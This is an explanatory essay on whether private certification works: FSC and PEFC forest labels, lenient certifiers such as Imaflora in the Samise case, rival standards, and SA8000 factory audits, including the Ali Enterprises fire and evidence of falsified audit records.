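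The Russian result is suggestive at best. The two groups had already begun to diverge between 2012 and 2013, before the vote, and the effect is no longer significant when the comparison includes concessions with smaller areas of intact forest. *Feasibility and effectiveness of global intact forest landscape protection through forest certification* (Zwerts, van der Linde and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that the policy may have slowed the growth of FSC's certified area. FSC now bars all Russian timber from certified supply chains, according to its *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation*, so the question no longer arises in Russia.

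The rule may have slowed the loss of intact forest in concessions that stayed certified. Concessions that held certificates in 2013 were losing about 3% of their intact forest a year. Isman et al. estimate that the policy reduced this rate by at least 0.7 percentage points, mostly between the vote and the date the rule took effect. Companies plan their harvests years ahead, so they may have changed their plans as soon as they heard about the rule.

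There are two reasons for caution. The policy did not measurably reduce the loss of tree cover, which is usually the main cause of damage to intact forests. The researchers also had only one measurement of intact-forest loss from before the vote, so they couldn't check whether the two groups had followed similar trends. By 2013 the certified concessions had already lost 38% of the intact forest they had in 2000, while the uncertified ones had lost 21%. Losses in the certified concessions might have slowed anyway if loggers had already reached the most accessible areas.

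Enforcement was weak in any case. Of the 58 concessions that held certificates in 2013, 15 lost more than 20% of their intact forest between 2016 and 2020, and nine exceeded even a relaxed limit that FSC introduced in 2018. The available audit reports for those nine recorded no major violation concerning intact forest. Some of the losses may have occurred outside the certified part of a concession. In one of the other six, an auditor reported a major violation after reviewing documents and reports from campaign groups. The company kept its certificate by updating its plans and procedures, and didn't have to compensate for the damage.

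### When an accreditation body helps

Isman's third chapter concerns accreditation bodies, which license certifiers. More firms in Uruguay obtained certificates after the country's accreditation body gained international recognition, so accreditation seems to have some commercial value, but this doesn't show that audits became more honest. In her model, accreditation has to be compulsory to help, and FSC does require it.

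Isman also concludes that an accreditation body should not be a profit-maximizing company. One likely reason is that such a company would charge certifiers as much as it could, and fees reduce the future profits a certifier would lose if it were caught cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating saves a certifier 10 and its future profits are worth 50. It stays honest if buyers would discover at least one fraud in five. If fees take half of those profits and do nothing to make cheating harder, it stays honest only if buyers would discover at least two in five.

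ASI can punish a certifier in one country without expelling it worldwide. In Myanmar, ASI sanctioned certifiers over FSC's labor requirements, and most of the certified companies there had their certificates suspended. When this did not reduce the risks enough, ASI decided to remove Myanmar from certifiers' licenses or to supervise more closely any certifiers that wanted to stay, according to FSC's *Update on the implementation of the core labour requirements in Myanmar*. ASI's *SCS Global Services* (2025), a report on an inspection of a certifier in Australia, lists that certifier's license as valid worldwide except in Belarus, Myanmar and Russia. ASI has also issued guidance on auditors who hide conflicts of interest. FSC's *New public guidance from ASI on strengthening integrity in certification practices* traces this guidance to a 2024 review of certification in China.

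### A Brazilian logging company and its certifier

A recent case in the Amazon shows how difficult it can be to tell whether a certifier was lenient or did not know about a problem. Samise, one of Brazil's largest logging companies, held an FSC certificate from the certifier Imaflora for a decade. In *Watch your step! The Dutch decking built with suspect Amazon timber*, Earthsight, a British nonprofit that investigates environmental crime, accuses Imaflora of acting too slowly against the company.

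In May 2023 the federal agency that manages Brazil's protected areas banned all of Samise's operations after finding evidence of fraud. Eleven days later Samise moved 3,800 cubic meters of timber to a sawmill. A court lifted the ban in July, partly because of DNA tests from a laboratory whose parent company was partly owned by Samise's owner. Inspectors then found that employees had been sanding identification numbers off logs, and on July 31 the Brazilian Forest Service suspended work in the concession. Imaflora suspended the certificate a week later, but it had taken no action during the earlier ban.

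Imaflora's *Company Response* (2026) states that Samise never told it about the first ban and that it learned of the problems only in August. Earthsight alleges that Imaflora ignored its auditors' advice to suspend Samise in January 2024. Imaflora denies this and says it suspended the certificate on February 1. It suspended the certificate twice more in 2025 and canceled it in March 2026, on the day Earthsight shared its findings. Imaflora called the timing a coincidence. Samise denies the allegations of illegality and says that the weather had erased many of the markings.

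Imaflora suspended Samise's certificate four times in under three years, so it does not appear to have ignored everything. But it reinstated the certificate each time until the last, and did not cancel it until six months after a court had convicted the company. Earthsight could not prove that the timber moved during the ban was the same timber that later reached Dutch importers. But it found that the importers received more than 1,000 cubic meters of Samise's wood while the certificate was suspended in 2023, and that shipping records labelled some of the exported wood as FSC.

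FSC's *Company Response* (2026) leaves decisions about Samise's certificate to Imaflora and confirms that FSC has no specific rule requiring companies to report a government suspension to their certifier. Even a strict certifier could therefore miss a suspension between annual audits unless it checked official records itself. Mongabay's *Dutch importers linked to suspect Amazon timber, investigation finds* (2026) reports that FSC acknowledged the gap and said it was committed to strengthening its systems. Brazil permanently ended Samise's concession on June 18, 2026.

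Earthsight has also charged more broadly that FSC fails to act against certifiers that approve clearly non-compliant companies. The sanctions in Myanmar show that this is not always true. On June 30, 2026, FSC announced that it had asked ASI to investigate "a recent report raising serious concerns" about companies' reporting duties and certifiers' auditing. FSC did not name the report.

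## Rival forest labels and the producers that never joined

The phrase "stuck at the bottom" comes from a 1990s debate about trade and pollution. Critics of free trade feared a race to the bottom, in which countries with strict standards would relax them to keep factories from moving abroad. Porter (1999), in *Trade competition and pollution standards*, used "stuck at the bottom" to describe industrializing countries whose standards were already low. If one of them tightened its rules alone, its manufacturers' costs would rise and buyers could turn to a neighbor, so competition kept standards low.

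*Stuck In the Mud?* (1997) had proposed a similar idea about governments in general, that competition for global markets slows improvements in environmental policy but doesn't reverse them. *Racing to the Bottom?* provides some evidence against a reversal. If standards were collapsing, the air should have become dirtier in Mexico, Brazil and China, which attracted more foreign investment than any other developing countries, but pollution trends there and in the United States contradicted this prediction. The trends don't show whether standards would have risen faster without the competition, which is the harm Porter's argument concerns.

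Porter was writing about countries, and this example extends his argument to companies and certification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary timber sells for $100 per cubic meter and certified timber for $105. A well-run logging company would need to spend $2 per cubic meter to meet the standard, so it joins and gains $3. A badly run company would need to spend $20, because it would have to cut fewer trees and train its crews. It would lose $15 by joining, so it stays out. If it improved without joining, it would lose the full $20, because it would still sell at $100 and its rivals would have spent nothing. If all the badly run companies had to spend the $20 at once, the price of timber would probably rise and cover part of the cost, but no company can cause that rise by improving first.

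A company in this position neither joins nor improves, and a stricter standard only adds to the changes it would have to make. If the argument is right, certified forests should be concentrated where managers already came close to meeting the standard.

### Where the certified forests are

By the end of 2025, FSC had certified 171.4 million hectares of forest, and its rival PEFC had certified 296 million. FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a separate figure for tropical forest. PEFC (2026) reports its area by country, and its tropical countries total about 25 million hectares if all of Brazil counts as tropical.

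| Label | Tropical forest (million hectares) | Temperate and boreal forest (million hectares) | Tropical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | 13.5 | 157.9 | 8% |
| PEFC | about 25 | about 271 | about 8% |

The two labels' areas can't be added together, because some forests hold both certificates. PEFC (2018) reported that this overlap was growing.

FSC has certified less than 1% of tropical forest, which makes up nearly half of the world's forest, and about 7% of the rest. The gap isn't closing, since FSC's certified tropical area grew by 7.3% in 2025 and its total area by 7.4%. The gap somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some tropical forests aren't logged commercially and their managers have little reason to seek a certificate.

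Certification also rises with national income. In *Seeing the trees for the forest*, Depoorter and Marx (2022) calculated the share of forest that FSC had certified by 2019. It was more than 10% in high-income countries, 3.8% in upper-middle-income countries and 1.6% in lower-middle-income countries. In low-income countries it was 0.02%, all of it in Madagascar, Mozambique and Uganda.

The stuck-at-the-bottom argument predicts this pattern, but so do other explanations. Depoorter and Marx use the same phrase, which they take from a 2010 study by Marx and Cuypers, but they emphasize a lack of money and technical skill. They also point out that national law in poorer countries tends to require less, so companies there have more to change. Either obstacle could keep a company from getting certified even if it had no competitors.

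In some countries the main obstacle may be that no buyer is asking for certified wood. A logging company that sells to local builders has no premium to gain from certification, whatever its rivals do. Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia have large forests, but none were certified under either label. None of the three countries exports much wood, and Angola ranks 90th in the world in wood exports. Countries with FSC-certified forests export, on average, about 50 times as much wood by value as countries without them.

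### Early joiners and companies that left

Much of FSC's early growth came in Sweden, Poland and the United States, where, according to Bartley, forest management was already fairly close to the standard. Activist groups, rather than consumers, created the demand by campaigning against large retailers, while the conservation group WWF organized companies willing to buy certified wood. Home Depot and Ikea were among the companies that agreed to promote FSC in their supply chains.

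A scheme that begins with companies like these will mostly select good performers. Benjamin Cashore, a political scientist who studies forest policy, argues that this is the right way to begin in *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets* (2015). He thinks companies already subject to the toughest government rules should get certificates quickly and without further hurdles. Their membership increases the supply of certified products, which makes it easier for buyers to insist on them. As demand grows, companies with worse practices need the certificate too, and the real improvements come when they join.

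The early joiners also gain an interest in rules that bind their competitors. Cashore compares this to political scientist David Vogel's "California Effect", in which highly regulated producers work with environmental groups on rules for the whole industry.

FSC did not follow this approach in parts of Canada, where its standards went far beyond already fairly strict government rules. Leading forest companies in British Columbia and the Maritime provinces withdrew their support. In Cashore's view, environmental groups had pushed for tougher rules on the companies that most needed an early reward. This is consistent with Isman's finding that stricter audits drive some forests out of certification, and with the possible loss of certificates in Russia after FSC's rule on intact forests. But Cashore's short account does not show what the Canadian companies would have done under an easier standard.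 A cheaper rival label might have attracted them anyway, and FSC's certified area grew considerably in Canada as a whole.

Cashore recommends easy standards for some schemes, but if a scheme aims to develop a model that governments can later turn into law, its standards can be very high and only a minority of companies has to join. He gives the example of green building councils, whose voluntary standards some cities have written into their building codes. But somebody has to persuade a government to pass the law.

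A scheme that aims to cover most of an industry depends on later companies joining. Depoorter and Marx found that FSC's certified area grew by an average of 18% a year from 2000 to 2013, but only 1.7% a year from 2013 to 2019. By 2019, FSC had certified about 5% of the world's forests. Growth continued in upper-middle-income countries, so some producers did join later, but the spread of certification slowed long before it reached the poorest countries.

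It is also unclear how much the later joiners improve. A study of 70 countries by Boubacar and Sissoko, which FSC highlights in its annual report, associated certification with greater forest cover, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries. That would support Cashore, because companies there usually have more to change. However, FSC had certified only 1.6% of the forest in those countries by 2019, so certification probably had little effect on national forest cover. A country where certification is spreading may also be enforcing its forest laws better. The studies comparing individual forests in Mexico and Peru are more informative, and neither found that certification reduced forest loss.

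Early joiners can also have much to improve. In Sweden, government inspectors found that owners had cut into protected areas at most certified sites. Certifying such owners without further requirements rewards them for being subject to a strict law, whether or not they obey it.

### What competition did to the written rules

Forest companies that disliked FSC soon had alternatives. Industry associations, landowners and sometimes governments set up their own labels in the United States, Canada, Germany, Sweden, Malaysia, Brazil and elsewhere, and these later joined under PEFC. The largest is the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the American Forest & Paper Association founded to be more industry-friendly than FSC. SFI now covers 145 million hectares in Canada and the United States, about half of PEFC's total.

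Competition between labels could ease or worsen the stuck-at-the-bottom problem. A label with modest requirements might bring in companies that find FSC too expensive and get them to make some improvements. But it might also let them satisfy buyers without changing anything. Many retailers accept either label, so a company that sells to them has little reason to choose the more expensive one.

Overdevest (2010), whose work Bartley summarizes, found that competition led the industry-backed labels to raise their standards. They needed credibility with buyers, and critics could easily compare their rules with FSC's. FSC in turn revised its labelling rules to gain market share. Bartley calls the result "something of a 'race to the middle'", though FSC's forest management requirements generally stayed strict.

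Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, reached a less reassuring conclusion about the gap between the labels. They compared the written rules of FSC's American standard and SFI on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether rival labels were converging, and the paper traces much of the disagreement to different ideas of what makes a rule strict. It separates three measures:

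- Scope is the number of issues that a standard addresses at all.
- Prescriptiveness is the share of issues on which it sets mandatory requirements.
- Policy settings, also called performance levels, are how demanding those requirements are, such as the maximum size of a clearcut.

The FSC and SFI standards covered similar issues, and this hardly changed, although both began to address carbon emissions in 2010. Both became more prescriptive, but FSC's did so faster, so the gap widened. To use invented numbers, if SFI went from 10 mandatory issues to 14 while FSC went from 20 to 30, the gap would grow from 10 to 16. A researcher who looked only at SFI would see competition raising standards, and one who only counted the issues covered would see two nearly identical labels.

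Policy settings are hard to combine into a single score, so Judge-Lord and colleagues compared them issue by issue. On many issues, SFI used language similar to FSC's but left out the costly obligation.

| Issue | FSC's American standard | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent on public and private land | A written policy that commits the company to respect their rights |
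| Turning forest into other land | Prohibited, except in limited areas with lasting conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Normally mapped as conservation forest | Support for conservation programs, with no duty to identify old growth |
| Threatened species | Survey for them or assume they are present | Protect them at known sites |

The requirements FSC added over the period were more likely to impose costs on companies than those SFI added, and many of SFI's may even have benefited companies. An industry label can help its members by organizing work that benefits them all, such as improving the industry's reputation. This may explain why SFI was more prescriptive than FSC on some issues.

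Overdevest's finding is compatible with the widening gap, since industry standards can rise while falling further behind FSC. For the producers at the bottom, the level of the easier standard matters more than the gap. If a company can join SFI by writing down policies it already follows, the label gives it a market advantage and no reason to change. If SFI's new rules require real work, the company makes some progress it would not have made under FSC alone, because it would not have joined FSC. We can't tell from the written rules which of these happened. The comparison also left out auditing and enforcement, and a modest rule may do more than a strict one if auditors enforce it more consistently.

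PEFC's growth in Africa suggests that a rival label can reach producers in the tropics. PEFC (2019) reported 0.6 million certified hectares on the continent, and by December 2025 the figure was 5.6 million. More than half of this is in the Republic of Congo, which had no PEFC-certified forest until 2024, according to PEFC's *Statistics, facts & figures* (2025). Some of this land may already have been FSC-certified, though, and the figures don't measure whether companies changed how they log it.

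### Land rights in Indonesia and China

Deforestation in Southeast Asia was one of the main reasons for creating forest certification, yet FSC certified few forests in Indonesia. Bartley investigated why in a comparison of Indonesia and China, based on 145 interviews with auditors, campaigners, companies and others between 2007 and 2014. He attributes the low number more to land than to competition.

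FSC requires companies to respect the customary land rights of indigenous people. The Indonesian state grants logging concessions with little regard for those rights, so a company may receive a valid permit for land that villagers consider theirs. The company can pay for better logging methods, but it can't decide on its own who owns the land. Bartley concludes that it was difficult, if not impossible, for companies to meet this part of the standard. FSC also prohibits clearing natural forest for timber plantations, and Indonesian companies were clearing a lot of it.

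Certifiers had limited power to change Perum Perhutani under these conditions. The state company regained some of its certificates after disarming its forest guards, but villagers still had little control over the land. The process was slow, partly because auditors had to consider the killing of another villager and worried that the company would use FSC's name for greenwashing.

Indonesia's new democracy also made certification slower and more expensive, because campaign groups were free to argue that no timber company should receive a certificate until land disputes were resolved. They rarely won, but auditors had to take their objections seriously. In China, the government suppressed such disputes, so auditors might never hear of them. FSC certification grew faster there, and Bartley found that auditors had approved apparent land grabs as compliant.

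China and Indonesia differ in many other ways, as Bartley acknowledges, so the comparison can't show exactly how much democracy slowed certification. It does show that the number of certified hectares in a country is a poor guide to how well companies manage its forests. Some Indonesian producers stayed out because people were able to object, rather than because of a lack of money or a fear of cheaper competitors, so a higher premium for certified wood would do little to solve the problem.

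Producers in Indonesia have since made more use of FSC's rival, PEFC, whose certified area there had reached 4.5 million hectares by the end of 2025. The area figures don't show whether these companies have settled any land disputes.

### Laws against illegal timber

Governments can help the producers with the lowest standards improve together, but trade rules made governments cautious about trying. In the early 1990s Austria passed laws that raised tariffs on tropical timber and required it to be labeled. When it became clear that other countries would challenge these laws as discriminatory, Austria repealed them and gave about $1.2 million to the organization that became FSC.

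Later laws targeted illegally harvested timber instead of tropical timber. The European Union adopted its Timber Regulation in 2010, and South Korea's Act on the Sustainable Use of Timbers followed in 2017. Under both laws, importers can use FSC certificates as evidence that they have checked their suppliers.

Cashore calls this approach "weeding out the bottom" and expects it to gain more support from industry than stricter certification would. Every company that obeys the law, even one with mediocre forestry, has an interest in stopping competitors that undercut it by breaking the law. In the example with the $20 cost, a ban also removes the disadvantage of being the first company to stop logging illegally, because its rivals can no longer sell illegal wood. Importers also have to trace where their wood comes from, and stricter certification could later use the same records.

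*Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) had already argued that private labels depend on public policy for much of their effect. It said campaigners should judge a standard partly by whether it could set off a race to the top later, even if the standard looked too weak at the time. A ban on illegal timber is a good example, because most of its promise lies in the stricter standards that might follow.

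A ban can only enforce the laws that a producing country already has. In Indonesia, wood from a state concession may be legal even if the state ignored villagers' claims to the land. Companies can also sell to countries with looser checks. Bartley describes how illegal logs from Indonesia supplied China's growing wood industry. A European law affects such wood only if it later reaches Europe, for example as furniture.

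Importers who rely on certificates also depend on how careful the certifiers are. Samise's wood reached Dutch importers while its certificate was suspended, even though the EU regulation was in force. This is a single disputed case, so it can't show how often this happens.

Legal recognition did not produce a surge in certification either. FSC's growth slowed sharply from 2013, three years after the EU adopted its regulation, and certification remained almost absent from low-income countries. This is only indirect evidence about the laws, since an importer can show that wood is legal without an FSC certificate, and illegal logging could fall without any increase in certification. Bartley's view that a binding international system for legal timber "holds great promise, along with some pitfalls" is a judgment about its potential.

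Governments have increased certification more directly as landowners. The Croatian state owns 71% of the country's forests, and FSC has certified 95% of that land. In Bolivia, by contrast, certification grew until 2005 and then declined. Espinoza and Dockry (2014), cited by Depoorter and Marx, attribute the decline to the loss of support from the government and international organizations and to weaker demand after the 2008 financial crisis.

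Gabon went furthest, announcing in 2018 that every logging concession would need FSC certification by 2022, to promote timber exports. Under such a rule, a company that complies doesn't lose business to domestic rivals that stay uncertified, though it may still lose business to loggers in neighboring countries. The rule also gives companies more reason to look for a lenient certifier, because a company that fails an audit can lose its right to log as well as its label.

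## SA8000 and the auditing of factory codes of conduct

Many clothing and shoe factories have to pass an inspection to stay in business because their customers demand it, whereas Gabon's loggers would have to pass one under their government's plan. According to Bartley, each of the world's 25 most valuable brands had labor or environmental rules for its suppliers by 2014.

Most brands write a code of conduct and send their own employees or a hired company to check suppliers against it. The brand usually decides which factories to inspect. The auditors give their report to the brand and issue no certificate.

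SA8000 is a certificate for a single workplace. Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York nonprofit, created the standard in 1997. It covers nine areas, including child labor, wages and safety, as Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reported. A factory applies for the certificate, pays for the audit and can show the result to any buyer. Inspection companies issue the certificates, and a related organization, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), accredits those companies. SAI reports more than 5,000 certified workplaces with over 2.8 million workers.

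SA8000 is reputed to be one of the toughest labor standards, partly because it requires a living wage and not just the legal minimum. Auditors have a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a living wage. Type Investigations' *The factory oversight industry protects profits not people* (2020) describes leaked audit reports from two Indian factories where the legal minimum was about $120 a month. The auditors calculated a living wage of $60 at one and $80 at the other, so both factories exceeded the standard by paying slightly more than the law required. A regional alliance of labor groups put the living wage at $390.

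### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On August 20, 2012, the Italian inspection company RINA issued an SA8000 certificate to Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Three weeks later, on September 11, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* gives official counts of 259 and 262. The exact number is uncertain because many bodies were burned beyond recognition and most workers had no formal contract. Police estimated that 1,293 people were in the building, but the factory had registered only 268 workers for social security.

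A federal investigation found that the factory had no fire alarms and that both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. Bars covered the windows. The owners had illegally built a wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, later reconstructed the fire and concluded that a working alarm alone would have saved many lives.

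RINA never visited the factory. It subcontracted the audit to RI&CA, a local company without SAAS accreditation, which inspected the site in June and July. After the fire, SAI commissioned its own investigation, which, according to Type Investigations, found that the auditors had missed or ignored many obvious dangers and accepted fake records of fire-safety training. The factory also employed hundreds more people than the audit report stated.

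The factory's managers also deceived the auditors. One survivor told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on audit days, and others recalled managers threatening to dismiss them unless they lied about working conditions. But managers could not have hidden a mezzanine during an audit, so deception does not explain everything the auditors missed.

RINA maintains that the factory met the standard at the time of the audit and that conditions changed in the following two months. That could explain a locked door or a missing extinguisher, but not why the auditors accepted fake training records.

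The cause of the fire remains in dispute. In June 2026 Pakistan's Supreme Court acquitted political activists whom a lower court had sentenced to death over it (The Express Tribune, *SC acquits MQM activists in Baldia factory fire case, overturns death sentences*, 2026). In October the court dismissed requests to review the acquittals (Abbasi, *SC dismisses Sindh govt's review pleas in Baldia factory fire case*, 2026). Unions and victims blame the factory's owners and government institutions and have demanded a new inquiry. Whatever the cause, alarms and open exits would have let more people escape.

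RINA, the certifier, lost little. It stopped its SA8000 audits in Pakistan but continued them elsewhere. SAAS banned subcontracting in Pakistan and, according to RINA, strengthened the standard's fire-safety requirements. The German discount chain KiK, the factory's main customer, paid $1 million in emergency relief and agreed in 2016, after years of campaigning, to pay another $5.15 million. The campaign's timeline, which runs to 2018, lists no payment to the families from SAI, SAAS or RINA.

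In 2018 survivors, unions and campaign groups filed a complaint against RINA in Italy under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The complainants signed a settlement drawn up by a mediator, but RINA refused to. The settlement would have led to payments to the families and obliged RINA to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. The Italian National Contact Point, the government office handling the complaint, could only make recommendations, which included a "humanitarian gesture without any implication in terms of liability" (*Italy*, 2020). RINA (2021) replied that it was committed to acting on the recommendations.

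In Isman's model, certifiers stay honest because they fear losing future profits. A certifier has little financial reason to refuse a doubtful client if it expects to lose business in only one country, even after the deadliest factory fire in Pakistan's history.

### Falsified records and lenient auditors

A clean audit report can come from a good factory, a factory that hides its violations or an auditor who overlooks them. As a rough formula,

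reported violations = actual violations × share left visible × share the auditor reports

Suppose a factory has 20 violations and hides half of them, and the auditor reports 60% of the rest. The report lists 6. If next year's report lists 3, that could mean the factory fixed half of its violations, that it hid three-quarters of them instead of half, or that a different auditor reported only 30% of the visible ones.

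Kishore Sharfudeen, a former RINA auditor in southern India, told Type Investigations how factories and auditors worked together to produce clean reports. Factories kept false books showing eight-hour days when people worked twelve. Training records listed workers who were absent on the day of the training. Managers told workers what to say, and auditors asked them questions like whether everything was fine at work. Sharfudeen accepted false books if they looked perfect, because he thought no factory could pass with its real ones.

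Most of the factories had hired consultants to get them through the audit, and the consultants also chose the certifier. RINA paid them "marketing fees" of up to 10% of the revenue from each client they brought, according to three people in the industry. Consultants who found RINA too strict could take all their clients to a competitor at once, which made certifier shopping much easier than it is among forest managers, who rarely switch.

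RINA's office also saved money by understating the number of workers at a factory, because SA8000's rules allowed shorter inspections for smaller workforces. In January 2010 Sharfudeen failed a knitwear factory that had blocked exits and missing fire extinguishers. His manager had passed it six months earlier. RINA dismissed Sharfudeen that August for low productivity, and he sent SAI dozens of audit reports and internal messages. SAI cleared RINA in October 2011, eleven months before the Karachi fire, although it had raised the understated worker numbers with RINA.

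Sharfudeen had reason to resent RINA, but a former colleague and internal emails support much of his account. Of the 13 auditors the reporter asked about consultants, 11 complained of the consultants' influence. SAI declined to comment on Sharfudeen's allegations, but it had acknowledged in its 2016 guide for auditors that SA8000 had lost credibility because auditors were unable or unwilling to recognize double books.

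Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labor relations researcher at Cornell University, and his team measured falsification on a much larger scale. They examined 40,458 factory audits from 13 countries over seven years, using data that companies agreed to share in return for anonymity. About 45% of the audits relied on falsified or unreliable information, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. The share was more than half in China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits. These figures imply a share below about 30% in the other countries combined.

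The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. A brand that rewards suppliers for good scores may therefore be rewarding the factories that are best at falsifying records. A review of Kuruvilla's 2021 book from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes an industry of paid coaches in China who help factories pass audits even when their conditions don't meet the code. The companies that shared their data are not a random sample, so the 45% can't be applied to factory audits in general.

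Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, compared different audits of the same factory to isolate the auditor's influence on the results. They used one large auditing company's data on 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Nearly all the audits were against codes of conduct, and the brands nearly always decided which factories to inspect. The average audit listed 6.5 violations.

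| Feature of the audit | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | −8% |
| A team member has audited the factory before | −4% |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more course | +2% |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | +6% |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | +7% |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each additional year of experience made less difference than the one before. Auditors told the researchers that workers in these factories were mostly women and spoke more openly to other women, which may explain part of the gender difference.

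The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability rather than randomly, as in the Gujarat experiment, so some bias is possible. For example, a buyer might start making a supplier pay for its audits once the supplier has improved, though the researchers found no sign of this in interviews.

Each of the effects is small. The strictest forest certifier in Isman's study reported almost three times as many violations as the most lenient, but she compared competing certifiers, while Short and colleagues compared teams within one company. Their method also can't detect violations that every team misses. If a factory hides its real wage records from all auditors equally well, a better-trained team may find one more blocked aisle but still not learn what workers are paid.

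### Whether audited factories improved

Nike has audited its suppliers for longer than most brands. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) analyzed its audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. According to the summary in *Evaluating the Impact of SA 8000 Certification* (Hiscox, Schwartz and Toffel, 2008), audit scores improved only slightly over time. In a separate Nike program that gave suppliers letter grades, more than 80% kept the same grade or got a worse one.

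Suppliers scored better when Nike's production specialists visited them often, when their factories were small and when their countries had stronger laws. Frequent visits may have helped, or Nike may have worked most closely with suppliers it already trusted. Locke and Romis later compared two similar Nike suppliers in Mexico that were subject to the same code. They found that one treated its workers noticeably better and attributed the difference to its production method, which relied on trained workers with more control over their jobs.

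Short and colleagues found more improvement in audit records. A factory's fourth audit listed 2.8 fewer violations than its first, out of an average of 6.5. The factories may have fixed these problems, but they may also have learned from the three earlier audits what auditors look for.

*Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling* (Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tests whether audit scores correspond to what workers receive at Chinese factories that supplied two international companies, one selling clothing and the other home products. Factories with better audit scores did not commit fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social insurance, according to Harvard Business School's summary of the paper. Long relationships with a buyer and large orders from it made no difference either. Two buyers are a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but the result is what we would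 expect if many factories falsify their records.

In 2008 Hiscox and colleagues knew of no evaluation of SA8000 itself. Later researchers used comparison groups, but they mostly examined company accounts. In *Performance implications of SA8000 certification*, Orzes, Jia and colleagues matched publicly traded certified companies with others of similar size in the same industry and compared their financial results.

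*SA8000 Certification and Firm Profitability, Wages and Sales* compares each of a few Italian manufacturers certified in 2009 or 2010 with a weighted combination of uncertified companies that had followed similar trends beforehand. It found no detectable effect on wages or profits and weak evidence that certification raised sales relative to assets. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect on wages. Italian companies also had less to correct than factories in Karachi, so little can be inferred from the result about SA8000's effects where conditions are worst.

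Nelson, Martin and Ewert (2007) studied working conditions under other codes. In South Africa, they compared 5 wine companies that had adopted a code with 15 that had not, and in Kenya, they compared 6 flower farms that had a code with 6 that did not. Workers under a code had better wages, hours and housing, though casual workers benefited less. The study had no measurements from before the companies adopted the codes, so the difference may exist because companies with better conditions were more likely to adopt one.

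Selection should matter less when a brand audits every supplier, because bad factories can't avoid the audit without losing the customer. But compulsory audits also give bad factories more reason to forge their records, since they could lose orders if the audit report is accurate.

### Why safety equipment improves more than workers' rights

Barrientos and Smith (2007), whose work Hiscox and colleagues review, studied the code of the Ethical Trading Initiative, a British alliance of companies, unions and charities. They surveyed 29 member companies and interviewed workers and managers at 23 supplier sites in five countries. Workers reported some improvement in safety, working hours and payment of the minimum wage, but little or no improvement in discrimination or in their freedom to form unions and bargain with their employer.

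One reason is that auditors can see safety equipment such as fire extinguishers, but to find out whether a supervisor harasses women or punishes union members, they need workers to speak honestly, and many workers are afraid to. Auditors spend only a day or a few days at a site, and many come from companies that specialize in technical or financial inspections. Three women at an Indian factory told Type Investigations' reporter that managers expected them to lie to auditors, then would not discuss their overtime until they were sure she was not a buyer.

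ISEAL's *'Good intentions are not enough'* gives an example of what audits miss. Auditors using the Sedex system, which many brands share, recorded 235,000 violations over three years. Only 935 of them (0.4%) specifically concerned gender, and the most common of these were easy for auditors to detect. Rights are also harder to judge consistently. Short and colleagues left freedom of association and collective bargaining out of their violation counts because auditors interpreted these rules differently from country to country.

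The changes also differ in what they cost the owner. A factory can buy extinguishers once and keep running as before. An independent union can demand higher pay every year and call a strike, so managers have more reason to resist it. In *Labour Standards in Global Production Networks*, Graz, Sobrino Piazza and Walter find the same pattern in the wider literature, with some progress on benefits, hours and safety but not necessarily on workers' rights to organize. They argue that workers need those rights to have a say in how standards improve.

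A separate Cornell analysis supports this argument, finding that factories complied significantly better with safety and labor laws when workers could bargain with managers. Workers are in the building every day and know about hazards such as locked exits. Still, factories where managers tolerate unions may have been better run to begin with.

The fire in Karachi is a reminder that visible problems only improve if the auditor looks for them and writes them down.

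### Yue Yuen and the role of government

Yue Yuen, the world's largest maker of athletic shoes and a supplier to Nike, Adidas and Reebok, improved in many of the ways that auditors can see. In the 1990s, campaigners exposed abuses in its parent company's factories. In Vietnam, for example, managers made workers run laps in the heat until many fainted. Brands and the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group, began sending auditors. According to Bartley, managers at Yue Yuen's huge complex in southern China first responded by falsifying records and coaching workers. As the audits continued, the company replaced toxic glues with safer ones, trained supervisors to control their tempers and opened counselling rooms for workers with grievances.

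In 2014 more than 40,000 workers at the complex went on strike for ten days after discovering that Yue Yuen was not making its legally required payments into their social insurance fund. The payments affected every worker's pension. Auditors had been visiting for more than a decade, and the company had won praise for going beyond what the law required.

Some strikers also demanded representatives of their own, and police detained some of the activists. Chinese law allows only the state-controlled union federation, so a factory there can't offer full freedom of association even if its managers want to. Yet auditors have passed Chinese factories on freedom of association under both brands' codes and SA8000. In countries that restrict unions, SA8000 requires factories to let workers elect their own representatives. A workers' committee can satisfy an auditor, although it has no independent union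 behind it and may have little power to bargain.

Indonesia's unions had more freedom after the country became a democracy, but they struggled to use the same codes to put pressure on employers. Bartley argues from these cases and his work on forests that local law and politics affect what managers can change, what workers dare to say and what auditors accept. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to hope, as many supporters of private standards do, that a demanding buyer can raise a factory to the best international practice whatever the local government does. He calls this the "hope of transcendence".

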